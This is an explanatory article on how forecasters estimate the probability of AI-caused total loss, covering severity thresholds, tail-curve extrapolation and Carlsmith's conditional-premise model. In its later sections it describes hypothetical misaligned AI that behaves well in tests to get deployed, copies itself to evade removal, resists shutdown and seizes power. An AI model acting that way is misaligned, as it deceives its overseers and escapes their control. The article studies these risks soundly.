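# From moderate harm to total loss: how forecasters scale up the severity of AI risk

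## What is being inferred, and from what

Artificial intelligence (AI) already causes harm on a small scale, and some researchers think it could one day cause a total loss, which can mean either human extinction or the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humanity. Forecasters try to estimate the probability of such a loss.

Nobody has observed a total loss of either kind, so forecasters have no frequency to look up, and they cannot wait for one. Grey and Segerie (2025) point out in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that humanity could not learn from such a failure and build better safeguards afterwards. There is evidence about smaller harms. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, holds more than 1,000 cases in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. People can also score harms that they cannot count. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Westerman and colleagues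 (2026) had 272 experts rate 24 kinds of AI risk for probability and severity.

Forecasters start with a smaller harm whose probability they feel able to judge, then ask how often harm of that size would turn into total loss. This approach is natural and probably unavoidable, but it can go wrong even before any data are used, because forecasters often mean different things by the smaller harm, by total loss, and by "turn into".

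### The levels in common use

Forecasters have no agreed scale of severity, but a few levels recur. One of the lowest is a billion dollars of damage. In the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), the computer scientist Stephen Casper says he and his co-authors count an AI-enabled terrorist attack as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. They chose those figures because some laws on frontier AI (the most capable models) use them. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts). In the survey behind its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, it set the threshold for its smaller harm event at 50 deaths or $100 billion.

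Companies tend to start from a higher level of harm. OpenAI's safety framework describes severe harm as thousands of people dead or injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars lost. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades such documents, quotes that level and objects that OpenAI attaches no probability to it for any specific risk. On Manifold, a play-money prediction market, traders have bet on a disaster with a million deaths or $100 billion in damage.

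The next level is far more severe. Most forecasting surveys define a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people, within five years. Metaculus, a forecasting site, has one more level between catastrophe and extinction. It is called near extinction, and it means the population falls by at least 95% within 25 years, leaving at most about 400 million people.

Sources define "catastrophe" differently, though. Grey and Segerie also set the threshold at about 10% of the world's population, but they count the people *affected*, and their examples include mass unemployment and a cyberattack that cripples a country's financial system. A reader who takes a probability based on their definition and applies it to the surveys' definition will be badly wrong.

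The money clauses cause a milder version of the same problem. Casper's level equates each death or serious injury with $20 million. The survey's level of 50 deaths or $100 billion works out at $2 billion a death. The institute's newer dashboard, on which AI models do the forecasting, has a level of 100,000 deaths or $220 billion, which is $2.2 million a death, roughly 900 times less. These ratios, which nobody proposed as the price of a life, determine which half of the condition is easier to meet, and the forecast will mostly concern that half. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) warns that the dashboard's figures for such levels are not forecasts of deaths alone. Forecasters could learn a good deal about the economy's exposure from a $100 billion cyberattack that killed nobody, but rather little about how AI might kill a tenth of humanity.

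The levels are also unevenly spaced. Going from 50 deaths to 800 million is a factor of 16 million, while going from 800 million to everyone is a factor of ten. A forecaster who starts at the lowest level therefore covers almost the whole range by inference. The last step, from 95% dead to all dead, increases deaths by a factor of only about 1.05, but it reduces the number of survivors from 400 million to none. Whether to measure that step in deaths at all is part of the dispute.

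### Exceedance and escalation

The exceedance probability of a given level of harm is the chance that harm reaches or passes that level. If X is the number of people AI kills in a given period, the exceedance probability of x deaths is P(X ≥ x). This probability can only fall or stay the same as x rises, because any period in which AI kills at least a million people is also one in which it kills at least a thousand.

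The escalation probability is the chance that harm reaches a higher level, given that it has reached a lower one. On a single scale of deaths it is just a ratio:

P(X ≥ y | X ≥ x) = P(X ≥ y) / P(X ≥ x), for y greater than x.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a forecaster gives a 4% chance to an AI disaster that kills at least a million people and a 1% chance to one that kills at least a tenth of humanity. The escalation probability between those levels is then 25%. In upward inference, the forecaster instead starts with the 4%, argues for the 25% on other grounds, and multiplies the two to get 1%. This step can be repeated through any number of levels, up to extinction. The multiplication is valid, but each ratio needs to be justified, and there has never been an AI disaster from which to estimate the ratios near the top.

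### Nested harm and precursor harm

A forecaster might give a 10% chance of an AI disaster that kills a million people, and a 20% chance that such a disaster ends in extinction. These estimates can be interpreted in two ways, and the difference matters.

On one reading, extinction counts as a million-death disaster, because anything that kills everyone also kills a million people. In this nested case, the higher level of harm cannot be more likely than the lower level, which includes it. Forecasters do break this rule. Thinly traded Manifold markets once stood at 56% for an AI disaster that kills at least 10,000 people and 55% for one that kills at least 1,000.

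On the other reading, the precursor case, the million deaths are an earlier and separate event. For example, an engineered epidemic might kill a million people, and extinction might or might not follow some years later. Total loss can also happen with no moderate disaster before it, so it may well be more likely than the precursor. Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's respondents were reasoning about precursors when they wrote that warning events would lead to protective rules before harm reached a tenth of humanity.

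Write M for the moderate harm and T for total loss. The chance of total loss is then

P(T) = P(M)·P(T|M) + P(not M)·P(T|not M).

The first term covers the futures in which the moderate harm happens and total loss follows. The second covers those in which total loss comes without it. It helps to count. Take 1,000 imagined futures, with extinction as the total loss and an earlier disaster of a million deaths as the moderate harm:

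| | Extinction | No extinction | All futures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier disaster with a million deaths | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| No such disaster | 5 | 895 | 900 |
| All futures | 25 | 975 | 1,000 |

P(M) is 10% and P(T|M) is 20%, so the first term is 2%. Of the other 900 futures, 5 end in extinction, so P(T|not M) is about 0.6% and the second term is 0.5%. Adding the two terms gives a P(T) of 2.5%.

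In the nested case the second term is zero, because no future can contain the extinction without the million deaths. The 5 futures that were in that term now belong in the first, and dropping them would wrongly give 2%. All 25 extinctions now pass the million-death level, so 105 futures reach it instead of 100, and the escalation probability is 25 out of 105, or about 24%. Multiplying that by the 10.5% chance of reaching the level gives 2.5% again, because nothing about the imagined world has changed.

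The main error to avoid is taking both figures from the precursor reading and then dropping the second term as though the harm were nested. With these numbers the error is small, giving 2% instead of 2.5%. But if 45 of the 900 quiet futures ended in extinction instead of 5, the true figure would be 6.5% and the mistaken calculation would still give 2%, missing more than two-thirds of the risk. How much of the risk comes from that second term is one of the main things forecasters disagree about.

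A question's exclusions can also keep total loss from being a subset of moderate harm. Forecasting questions about AI malfunctions often exclude harm that a person ordered. Under such a rule, an extinction that began with a human order would not count even as moderate harm. Different deadlines can have the same effect, so the chance of extinction by 2100 can exceed the chance of a million deaths by 2030 without contradiction.

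P(T|M) is easily mistaken for a claim about causes. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a blog post about what AI forecasters have still to prove, illustrates the difference with an election. Someone who asks whether the economy will go down if the Democrats win usually wants to know what the win would *cause*, and a conditional forecast does not answer that. In the table, extinction is 36 times as frequent after a million-death disaster as without one. That could be because such disasters cause extinctions, or equally because both tend to happen in worlds full of powerful and badly controlled AI. In the second case, a government that averted the smaller disaster by luck or good policing would still face the systems that could have caused it, so the remaining risk of extinction need not fall to 0.6%. Averting the disaster might even raise that risk, if the disaster would have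 frightened people into acting.

### Losing control without dying

Extinction, the total loss discussed so far, is the end point of a scale of deaths, but disempowerment is not. The philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes three forms of disempowerment in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*. Under domination, AI systems hold illegitimate power over people and can make them do what they otherwise would not. Under incapacitation, people lose the capacity to build a flourishing life, including even the means of getting food and shelter. Under disenfranchisement, humanity as a species loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Incapacitation is the form most clearly connected to deaths. A disenfranchised humanity could have no more say in its future than farm animals have in theirs, yet still be numerous, healthy and well fed.

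Bales has in mind AI systems that actively seize power, but people could also lose power more slowly, through gradual disempowerment. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest* explains this to general readers with the example of a company that makes hammers. Robots begin to make hammers faster than its line workers, and AI agents become able to run the business side. If the same substitution spreads through the rest of the economy and then to society's main decisions, people end up approving choices they no longer make or understand. This could happen without a disaster that kills a million people, or even 50, so a forecaster who waits for one as a warning might not see one before the disempowerment is complete.

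Bales argues that disenfranchisement could make extinction more likely. People who care whether humanity survives now make many of the decisions its survival depends on, and if AI systems without that concern took over those decisions, a safeguard would be lost. He also points out that an extinct humanity has no influence over anything. Nearly every extinction is therefore also a disenfranchisement, though many disenfranchisements might never lead to extinction. A forecaster's probability of disempowerment should therefore normally be at least as high as their probability of extinction, provided that the definition of disempowerment includes extinction. Bales argues that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require extremely strong AI systems, and he calls the case for expecting such systems speculative.

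"Existential catastrophe" is broader still. Bales cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, which includes extinction and anything else that permanently and drastically destroys the potential for desirable future development. Grey and Segerie include permanent disempowerment and a totalitarian regime that nobody can ever remove. Some forecasters have used a numerical definition that covers extinction or a collapse in which the world's population stays under 1 million, or its yearly output under $1 trillion, for at least a million years. Even in this definition, the output threshold does not measure deaths.

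If M is a million deaths and T is extinction, T can be read as nested within M, and the second term of the formula can drop out. That reading fails if T is permanent disempowerment, because people can lose control without the deaths, and P(T|not M) may be the larger part of the risk. Even a well-fitted curve of death tolls can extend only as far as extinction, so it can't capture disempowerment without mass deaths. The Forecasting Research Institute accordingly has its AI forecasters estimate disempowerment separately from catastrophe.

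### Where forecasters part

There are four competing views on how to estimate these quantities, or whether to try. Some forecasters estimate the escalation probability by fitting a curve to the death tolls of past disasters and extending it upward. Others, including the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, divide the path to total loss into a series of conditions, estimate the probability of each given those before it, and multiply. A third group thinks total loss is a separate kind of event with its own causes, so that most of its probability lies in the second term and the frequency of smaller harms is weak evidence about it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the use of such estimates to guide government policy. They argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* that no validated model or method supports any of these numbers,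 although they think well of quantitative forecasting in general.

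## The view that the curve of past disasters can be extended

For several kinds of disaster, frequency falls in a regular way as severity rises, and some forecasters treat that regularity as evidence about unprecedented disasters. They can estimate the slope of the curve from the many records of small wars, accidents and attacks. If the curve keeps its shape from a thousand deaths up to ten million, it seems reasonable to ask what it implies for eight billion. The forecaster doesn't have to explain how humanity would die, and anyone who doubts the result can refit the curve to the same data.

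Hanson (2007), an economist, gave an early version of this argument in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*. He observed that severity seems to follow a power law for many types of disaster. Under this law, most of the expected harm from wars and earthquakes (the size of each possible event multiplied by its chance) comes from extreme events that kill most people on Earth, so anyone who worries about wars should worry especially about the largest. Hanson also gave a reason to expect harm to grow faster than the shock that causes it. Productive societies depend on many kinds of capital that people have carefully matched to one another. A large disruption can upset this matching, discourage cooperation and reduce output by far more than it destroys directly.

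### A power law for wars

Under a power law, the exceedance probability is

P(X ≥ x) = (x/m)^-(a-1),

where m is the lowest severity that the fit covers and a is the exponent. A lower exponent means a heavier tail, with more probability on very large events.

For wars, with m = 1,000 battle deaths and a = 1.5, the chance that a war reaches x deaths is one divided by the square root of x/m. For 10,000 deaths that is 1/√10, or about 32%, and each further tenfold rise in deaths divides the chance by about 3.2. For 8 billion deaths, x/m is 8 million, its square root is about 2,800, and the chance is about 3.5 in 10,000 per war.

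The escalation probability for a tenfold step is therefore 32% wherever the step begins. A war that has killed 10,000 people is as likely to reach 100,000 as a war that has killed 800 million is to reach 8 billion. The method is convenient because a forecaster can measure the ratio at death tolls many wars have reached and apply it at death tolls no war has reached. Hanson's point about expected harm also follows, because under this law, if death tolls stop at 8 billion, wars that kill at least a tenth of humanity account for more than two-thirds of the expected deaths.

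Curves fitted to real wars give results close to the worked example. In *Only the Dead*, the political scientist Bear Braumoeller put the chance that a given war becomes twice as bad as the Second World War at about 1 in 200, and the chance that it kills 8 billion people at 3 in 10,000. The worked example gives about 1 in 180 for the first, using the Correlates of War dataset's figure of 16.6 million battle deaths in the Second World War. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) uses an exponent of 1.53, give or take 0.07, for interstate wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths. About half of the 95 interstate wars from 1823 to 2003 were that large. The paper does not extend the curve to extinction, but doing so gives about 3 in 10,000 per war, or between 1 and 8 in 10,000 across the exponent's margin. Interstate wars have begun about once every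 two years since 1823. At that rate, Braumoeller's figure implies a chance of roughly 1% that a war kills everybody by 2100.

Small changes in the exponent make a large difference that far along the curve. Across six papers and Braumoeller's book, estimates of the exponent for battle deaths range from 1.35 to 1.74 and average 1.60. With m still at 1,000, the lowest estimate gives a probability of 38 in 10,000 for 8 billion deaths and the highest gives 8 in a million, a difference of almost 500 times. The average gives 0.7 in 10,000, about a fifth of the figure in the worked example. All seven works found a power law plausible, but only two tested other curves, and both found that those curves fitted the wars too.

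*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) points out that when the exponent is this low (below 3), the mean or the variance of war sizes, or both, is infinite, so the sample figure never settles on a stable value, however much data is collected. Long quiet periods can then occur by chance and look like trends. The absence of a world war since 1945 is therefore hard to tell apart from luck, and the record can't prove that future wars will be smaller.

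Battle deaths are also the wrong unit for extinction, which would kill civilians too. If three other people died for every soldier killed, 2 billion battle deaths would be enough to end humanity, and the chance in the worked example would double to 7 in 10,000. This correction is modest compared with the effect of the exponent.

### Why the slope might hold

The case for extending the curve is much stronger if something about wars produces it, because a curve that just happens to fit could change shape anywhere beyond the data. Clauset and colleagues think they have found what produces it. Using annual battle deaths for 1946 to 2008, they calculated an escalation factor for each year of each conflict by dividing the next year's deaths by the current year's. With each additional year of war, there was about a 10% chance that deaths would roughly double, and about a 1% chance that they would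 grow tenfold or more. Across the civil wars, deaths were about as likely to rise by a factor of ten or even a hundred as to fall by the same factor.

Multiplying random escalation factors together tends to produce heavy tails, because a few conflicts draw several large factors in a row. To test the idea, Clauset and colleagues simulated wars by drawing a duration, a death toll for the first year and a series of escalation factors. Simulations of interstate wars without escalation never produced enough large wars. When the team drew two escalation factors for every year of fighting, the simulated sizes closely matched the real ones.

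Very large civil wars are rarer than the pattern for interstate wars would imply, because the killing in a civil war tended to subside once it passed about 500 deaths a year. Clauset and colleagues suggest that a single country's population may limit how far the fighting can grow, and that rebels can't raise money and soldiers the way states can.

This finding matters for extinction because humanity is also a single population. Interstate wars can grow by drawing in more states, but a war that had already killed a billion people would have few states left to draw in, and it might behave more like a large civil war than a small interstate one. The evidence that interstate wars keep escalating is also weaker than the close match suggests. Only 18 of the interstate conflicts in the annual data lasted more than a year. Clauset and colleagues saw no tendency for the large ones to subside, but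 to simulate interstate wars they had to use the escalation factors of civil wars, leave out the tendency to subside, and multiply the first-year deaths by 20.

### Where the curve has to stop

With a = 1.5, the power law gives a disaster that kills at least 800 million people a 32% chance of killing at least 8 billion, and one that kills at least 8 billion the same chance of killing at least 80 billion. Only about 8 billion people are alive, so the law must fail at some point, and it may well fail at death tolls below the whole population. Grilo (2024), in *Can a conflict cause human extinction?*, fitted curves to six centuries of conflict deaths and found that the probability of larger tolls falls much faster once a year's deaths pass about 0.1% of the world's population. He says this is to be expected because deaths cannot exceed the number of people alive.

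The ceiling alone does not determine the chance of extinction, because it is consistent with different assumptions about the largest wars. The worked law would give three or four of every 10,000 wars a death toll of 8 billion or more. A forecaster might assume that everybody dies in those wars, which leaves the chance of extinction at 3.5 in 10,000. Or they might assume that those wars end before everybody is dead, in which case the chance could be close to zero.

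Choosing between them requires knowing what stops a war. Armies would struggle to keep fighting after nine people in ten had died, and even before then supply would become harder and the public would press for peace. But weapons have changed. No nineteenth-century army could have killed everyone, however long it fought, while an engineered pathogen might keep killing after everyone directing the war had died. Past death tolls contain very little information about either point.

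### When the choice of curve decides the answer

A forecaster who doesn't want to assume a power law can fit the generalised Pareto distribution instead. Above a chosen threshold u, its exceedance probability is

P(X ≥ x | X ≥ u) = (1 + k(x − u)/s)^(-1/k),

where s sets the scale and k the shape. If k is positive, the far tail is a power law with 1/k in the place of a − 1. If k is zero, the tail thins exponentially. If k is negative, the tail stops at a maximum severity of u − s/k. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with rare large events, gives a general reason to expect tails to take this form once the threshold is high enough. It gives no guarantee that the available data reach that high.

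Grilo tried this family along with many others. He used Peter Brecke's Conflict Catalog, which covers the years 1400 to 2000 and counts both soldiers and civilians, including those who died of disease and hunger. For each year, he calculated conflict deaths as a share of world population. A share of 100% in one year would mean extinction, but a war that killed 8 billion people over a century might not, since people would keep having children.

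The catalogue misses most of the early deaths, so Grilo scaled up the recorded death counts. Brecke guessed for him that the catalogue included 3 to 5% of deaths in 1400 and 90% by 1900, but called these figures "not much better than a wild-assed guess". The correction moves the worst years from the two world wars to the Thirty Years' War of 1618 to 1648.

Grilo then fitted 111 types of distribution to the worst tenth of the years. The median annual chance that conflict causes extinction was zero across these distributions, and the 95th percentile was about 5%. He rejects the 5% figure as clearly too high, because at that rate humanity would have had about 4 chances in 100 trillion of surviving from 1400 to 2000. The power law gave a chance of effectively zero, and the generalised Pareto gave 0.035% a year. On another record, of soldiers' deaths from 1816 to 2014, the power law gave the higher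 chance, about 0.012% a year, and the generalised Pareto gave zero.

Because the results varied so much, Grilo puts more weight on power laws he fitted to smaller and smaller groups of the worst years. The estimated annual risk depends on where the fit begins. It is about 0.012% for roughly the worst half of the years, about 0.001% when the fit starts at years in which conflict killed 0.1% of humanity, and about 9 in a trillion for the worst 32 years. Grilo prefers fits of this last kind because those years are closest in severity to the event in question. That is reasonable, but years of the same war are not independent, so the 32 years may represent only a handful of wars.

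A chance of 9 in a trillion a year means one extinction about every 110 billion years, roughly eight times the age of the universe. Critics of such figures reply that nobody can be that sure of a curve. Suppose a forecaster is 99% confident in it and gives the remaining 1% to the generalised Pareto, which puts the chance at 0.035% a year. The weighted average is 3.5 in a million a year, about 400,000 times higher, and almost all of it comes from the generalised Pareto, which the forecaster thinks is probably wrong. The estimate then depends mainly on uncertainty over which model is right and hardly at all on the data.

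Those who prefer the median object that an average gives too much weight to outliers. They add that a model implying a high risk of extinction deserves less weight because no past conflict has come near to causing it. Humanity's survival supports them up to a point, since it rules out an extinction risk of 5% a year. But at 0.035% a year, or 3.4% a century, humanity would have had about an 81% chance of surviving the same six centuries, so its survival is almost no evidence against that rate. The history of conflict leaves open any rate between zero and 0.035% a year.

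### A heavier tail than the engineers predicted

It is unclear from the wars whether a power law overstates the top of the range. In nuclear power, experts made the opposite mistake. Engineers estimate the risk of a reactor accident by drawing trees of possible failures and attaching a frequency to each branch, a method called probabilistic safety assessment. Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2013), in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, compared the method's predictions with what had happened.

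Even the more pessimistic safety assessments implied about one case of core damage and about 0.1 large releases of radioactivity over the industry's 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years. The industry had suffered three to five cases of core damage and two to four large releases. Sornette and colleagues concede that so few events prove little, so they widened the comparison to 99 incidents that each killed someone or cost more than $50,000. The losses followed a power law in which the chance of exceeding a given loss falls as that loss to the power 0.7, which is an exponent of about 1.7 in the notation used for wars. Beyond $1 billion, the likelihood of a loss fell much faster in the assessments than in the record, and the assessments underestimated the frequency of losses that large by a factor of about 100.

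To explain so large a gap, Sornette and colleagues modelled an accident as a cascade. At each level it goes on to the next with probability β, and each further level multiplies the added damage by Λ. When Λ is above 1 the losses have a power-law tail, with

a − 1 = |ln β| / ln Λ.

The engineers' curve corresponds to β = 0.90 and Λ = 1.05. This makes a − 1 about 2.2, so a tenfold rise in damage divides the chance by more than 140. The recorded losses correspond to β = 0.95 and Λ = 1.10, which makes a − 1 about 0.54, so the same rise divides the chance by only about 3.5. (The directly measured tail, at 0.7, is somewhat thinner.) Raising the chance of escalation at each level from 90% to 95% and slightly increasing the multiplier is enough to turn a mild tail into an extreme one. An engineer who examined any single level would have been very unlikely to notice the error.

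Another of their results should encourage people who extend curves. The nuclear industry had about 3.6 incidents a year between the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986, and slightly more than 2 a year after Chernobyl, but the shape of the tail did not change significantly. Better safety seems to have made accidents rarer but no less likely to grow once they started, so the escalation ratios held steady through decades of changing technology. The comparison is rough because some of the groups contained only 25 incidents, too few to reveal anything but a large change.

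Sornette and colleagues also warn that the database, which a single researcher compiled partly from press reports, is not reliable enough to base policy on. The study covers losses up to the scale of Chernobyl and Fukushima. It is good evidence that experts can badly underestimate the part of a tail just beyond their experience, but no reactor accident can show whether a tail continues for several more powers of ten.

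### Solar storms and a much shorter extrapolation

All these disputes involve long extrapolations. A war would need about 480 times the battle deaths of the Second World War to reach 8 billion. Forecasters of solar storms, by comparison, have to extend the curve only a little way.

In 1859 a solar storm known as the Carrington event disturbed the Earth's magnetic field so strongly that people saw auroras as far south as Havana. Researchers estimate that it weakened the field near the equator by about 850 nanotesla. The strongest storm in the modern record, which begins in 1957, reached 589 nanotesla in March 1989. Extending the curve from that storm to the Carrington event means extrapolating by a factor of about 1.4, with roughly 65 smaller storms per decade to fit the curve.

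Roodman (2017), in *Updating My Risk Estimate for the Geomagnetic “Big One”*, fitted a generalised Pareto distribution to these storms. The astronomer Peter Riley had earlier put the chance of another Carrington event at 12% a decade. Roodman objected that Riley had assumed the storms followed a power law, even though it fitted them poorly. Roodman first estimated the chance at 0.33% a decade, with a 95% interval of 0–4%. He later raised the estimate to 0.70% to correct for small-sample bias, and widened the interval to 0–11.6%.

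He widened the interval because he had tested the usual methods of calculating such intervals on millions of artificial datasets for which he knew the right answer. With most of the methods, the supposed 95% intervals contained the answer only 85 to 90% of the time. The method he chose, which does not assume a large sample, came close to 95%. Open Philanthropy, the funder that published this work, had already cautioned that extreme value theory cannot reliably estimate the size of a 1,000-year storm from 10 years of data.

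A simple count gives a much higher estimate. The forecasting group Samotsvety applied Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of an event as (events + 1)/(trials + 2). One Carrington event in the 165 years to 2024 gives 2/167 a year, or about 11.3% a decade. They also tried assuming a 50% chance of an equally strong storm in the next 165 years, which gives 4.1% a decade. Samotsvety's forecasters chose such methods, or a longer historical record, over Roodman's fit. In their view, fitting the tail assumes that ordinary storms reveal a lot about extreme ones. If the true rate were 0.7% a decade, the chance of seeing a Carrington event in those 165 years would have been only about 11%.

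The count has its own weakness, because its period begins with the storm it counts, which pushes the estimate up. The estimate also rises to 17.2% if the storm of May 1921 qualifies. The two methods' central estimates differ by a factor of 16, although Roodman's interval is wide enough to contain both. Even with hundreds of storms on record and an extrapolation of less than 50% beyond them, the statistical estimate still ranged from zero to one in nine per decade. Intervals for human extinction should be far wider.

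### Carrying the curve over to AI

Forecasters have no curve of past AI disasters to extend. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, uses terrorism to show how uncertain such an extrapolation is even when the data are about as good as a forecaster could hope for. A study of more than 13,000 attacks over 50 years found that deaths per attack followed a power law. Extending it to all of humanity gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction by terrorism over the next 50 years, a figure that titotal advises readers not to take very seriously. The trend held over three powers of ten in deaths per attack, and the extrapolation extends it over seven more. A slight downward bend would reduce the estimate to a thousandth of that or less, and the exponent varied between 1.5 and 3 during the study period. AI has killed far fewer people than terrorism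 has, so a slope estimated from its records would be even less certain.

Forecasters can still borrow a slope from other disasters. Suppose an AI disaster has killed a million people and the forecaster wants the chance that it kills all 8 billion. The answer depends on the class of disaster from which the exponent comes (the last row assumes that the terrorism study measured its exponent in the same way as the others):

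| Source of the exponent | Exponent a | A tenfold rise divides the chance by | Chance of 8 billion deaths, given 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wars, lowest published fit | 1.35 | 2.2 | 4.3% |
| Wars, worked example | 1.5 | 3.2 | 1.1% |
| Nuclear accidents, recorded losses | 1.7 | 5.0 | 0.19% |
| Wars, highest published fit | 1.74 | 5.5 | 0.13% |
| Terrorism, steepest period | 3 | 100 | 1 in 64 million |

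Samotsvety gave a 10% chance that AI kills more than a million people in a single year of the coming decade, with individual forecasts ranging from 1% to 40%. Multiplying that 10% by the first row gives about a 0.4% chance of extinction, while multiplying it by the last row gives about 1 in 640 million. The choice of row therefore affects the result much more than the forecasters' disagreement does.

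Another approach takes the frequency of disaster directly from cases that resemble AI in some way. One such reference class is the arrival of a more capable species. Estimates of the share of other species that die out as a result range from zero to 67%, with an average near 7%. A second reference class is known threats to humanity, such as asteroids, supernovae and biological attack, which suggest a risk of at most about 0.06% over fifty years.

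A third class is earlier inventions that people had reason to fear, none of which has caused extinction. A variant of Laplace's rule puts the chance that the next such invention will cause extinction at 0.5/(n + 1), where n is the number so far. Counting seven broad categories of threatening invention gives about 6%, while counting 80 separate inventions gives about 0.6% from the same history. The starting probability that AI causes extinction by 2070 can range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how a forecaster selects and combines classes like these.

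*Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* starts with the events that killed the largest shares of humanity and examines what drove them. Its author, who works on AI, argues that AI has several of the same properties. It can copy itself, as a pathogen does, and adapt quickly to new data. AI systems may also coordinate and seek power, as organised groups of people do. These similarities are a fair reason to take the risk seriously and to look at plagues and conquests before product recalls. But they don't measure the risk, because AI disasters could share these properties and still follow a curve with a different exponent.

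Grilo draws the opposite lesson from history. Weapons improved throughout the six centuries of his data, yet the tail was still thin, so he would want extraordinary evidence before giving a conflict fought with AI a decent chance of ending humanity. His argument is stronger for wars in which people use AI against other people than for AI systems that act on their own. Every conflict in his data depended on people to keep it going, and most of them wanted somebody on their own side to survive. For titotal, too, the trouble is that the technology will change. A curve fitted to deaths from AI so far would probably imply a very low chance of extinction, but it would describe the systems that caused those deaths, and the systems people fear do not exist yet.

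## The view that the chance should be built from conditional steps

Curves fitted to past disasters carry over poorly to AI, partly because AI might do harm by a different process. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up, but a capable AI system with the wrong goals might actively resist the people trying to stop it, since losing power would make its goals harder to achieve. Forecasters who worry about this want a method that accounts for how the harm would grow, so they list the events that would have to happen between now and total loss and estimate the chance of each, given that the earlier ones have happened.

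For three events the rule is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) · P(B|A) · P(C|A and B),

and it extends to any number. The rule holds whether or not the events are independent, and it assumes nothing about the shape of a tail. It also lets a forecaster bring different evidence to each step. Trends in computing bear on whether powerful systems will exist, while the history of regulation bears on whether governments could contain them. Two people who disagree about the total can find the step that divides them, and a reader who rejects one figure can replace it and keep the rest. For a kind of disaster that has no record to fit, these are real advantages.

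### Carlsmith's six premises

The standard example is Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which he wrote at Open Philanthropy. A later search of two online forums for worked-out models of AI risk found eleven, and ten of them were reviews that put different numbers into Carlsmith's model.

His argument concerns AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power today, such as research, engineering or persuasion. They make and carry out plans. And they understand the world well enough to see what gaining power would do for them. He calls these APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). The danger comes from misaligned ones, whose faulty goals would lead them to seek power in ways their makers did not intend. He gave each premise a credence, meaning a subjective probability, on the assumption that the premises before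 it are true:

| Premise, by 2070 | Credence | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Aligned APS systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways, and together do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
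| 5. Some of this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The second premise could fail if collections of narrow systems that do no planning are good enough for most work. On the third, Carlsmith expects ordinary testing to expose many faults and the threat of lawsuits and public anger to make companies careful. But a misaligned system might behave well in tests so that its makers deploy it. If the first three premises hold, he thinks less careful developers will probably use such systems anyway and pressure others to follow, so he gives the fourth premise 65%.

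The moderate harm in this chain is a trillion dollars of damage, with a chance of about 13.5%. The total loss is humanity's permanent disempowerment, at 5.4%. Extinction is one way this could happen, but Carlsmith does not estimate its chance separately. The sixth premise is a value judgement about whether disempowerment would drastically reduce the potential value of humanity's future. He says he has not thought very much about this premise.

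He would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that don't fit the premises. In May 2022 he raised the total to above 10%. His note on the change gives no new figures for the separate premises, so readers can't tell from it which step he had come to think more likely. A reader who is certain that APS systems will arrive can set the first premise to 100%, which raises the original product from 5.1% to 7.9%.

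### From a trillion dollars to everyone

The fifth premise is the escalation probability, and Carlsmith stresses that its two levels are far apart. His threshold of a trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. He also cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, sixteen times his threshold, and nobody lost control of civilisation as a result. The amount of damage is therefore a poor guide to how close humanity is to disempowerment, and the cause of the damage matters much more.

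Several things could stop the harm from growing. An AI system that outperforms any single person may still be weaker than large organisations equipped with well-behaved AI. To grow stronger, it would need money and computing power, and perhaps laboratories and factories, which are hard to hide. It might also have to compete with other misaligned systems. After a serious incident, companies could recall products, and governments could pass laws or agree on bans. Carlsmith points out that accidents led some countries to cut back on nuclear power and people have largely avoided cloning humans. Warning shots (smaller failures that frighten people into acting) could start this response early.

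Carlsmith also gives reasons to expect the harm to spread. A system that has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers could be very hard to remove. If AI improves quickly, people will have little time to learn from one failure before they face a more capable system. Developers who choose safer but weaker AI may lose ground to those who don't. Some misaligned systems might behave well for a long time after deployment and seize power only once other failures had disrupted society enough to make it worth the risk, so one disaster could make the next more likely. Humans could also lose power without any single system taking over the world. Carlsmith compares this to the position of chimpanzees, who are powerless next to humans even though no human institution rules the whole world.

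Carlsmith explains his 40% figure in a few sentences. He says that escalation is not a foregone conclusion, that things would look "dire" by then, and that it is "far from certain" that the world would get its act together. Those are reasons to avoid figures near zero or 100%, but they would fit 20% or 60% about as well as 40%. The figure is an intuition informed by a long analysis, and Carlsmith doesn't claim it is more than that. When he put low and high figures into all the premises, the total ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%, and he reports that his central estimate moves between 1% and 10%, partly with his mood.

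Others who have considered the same step differ widely. A group of superforecasters scored his premises. Separately, a survey put similar questions to 42 readers of three online forums where AI risk is a common topic, and 14 of them described themselves as at least marginally expert. The table puts each group's fifth premise into Carlsmith's chain and leaves his other figures alone:

| Source of the figure | Fifth premise | Resulting total |
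|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 5% | 0.6% |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | 40% | 5.1% |
| Survey, non-experts | about 50% | about 6.4% |
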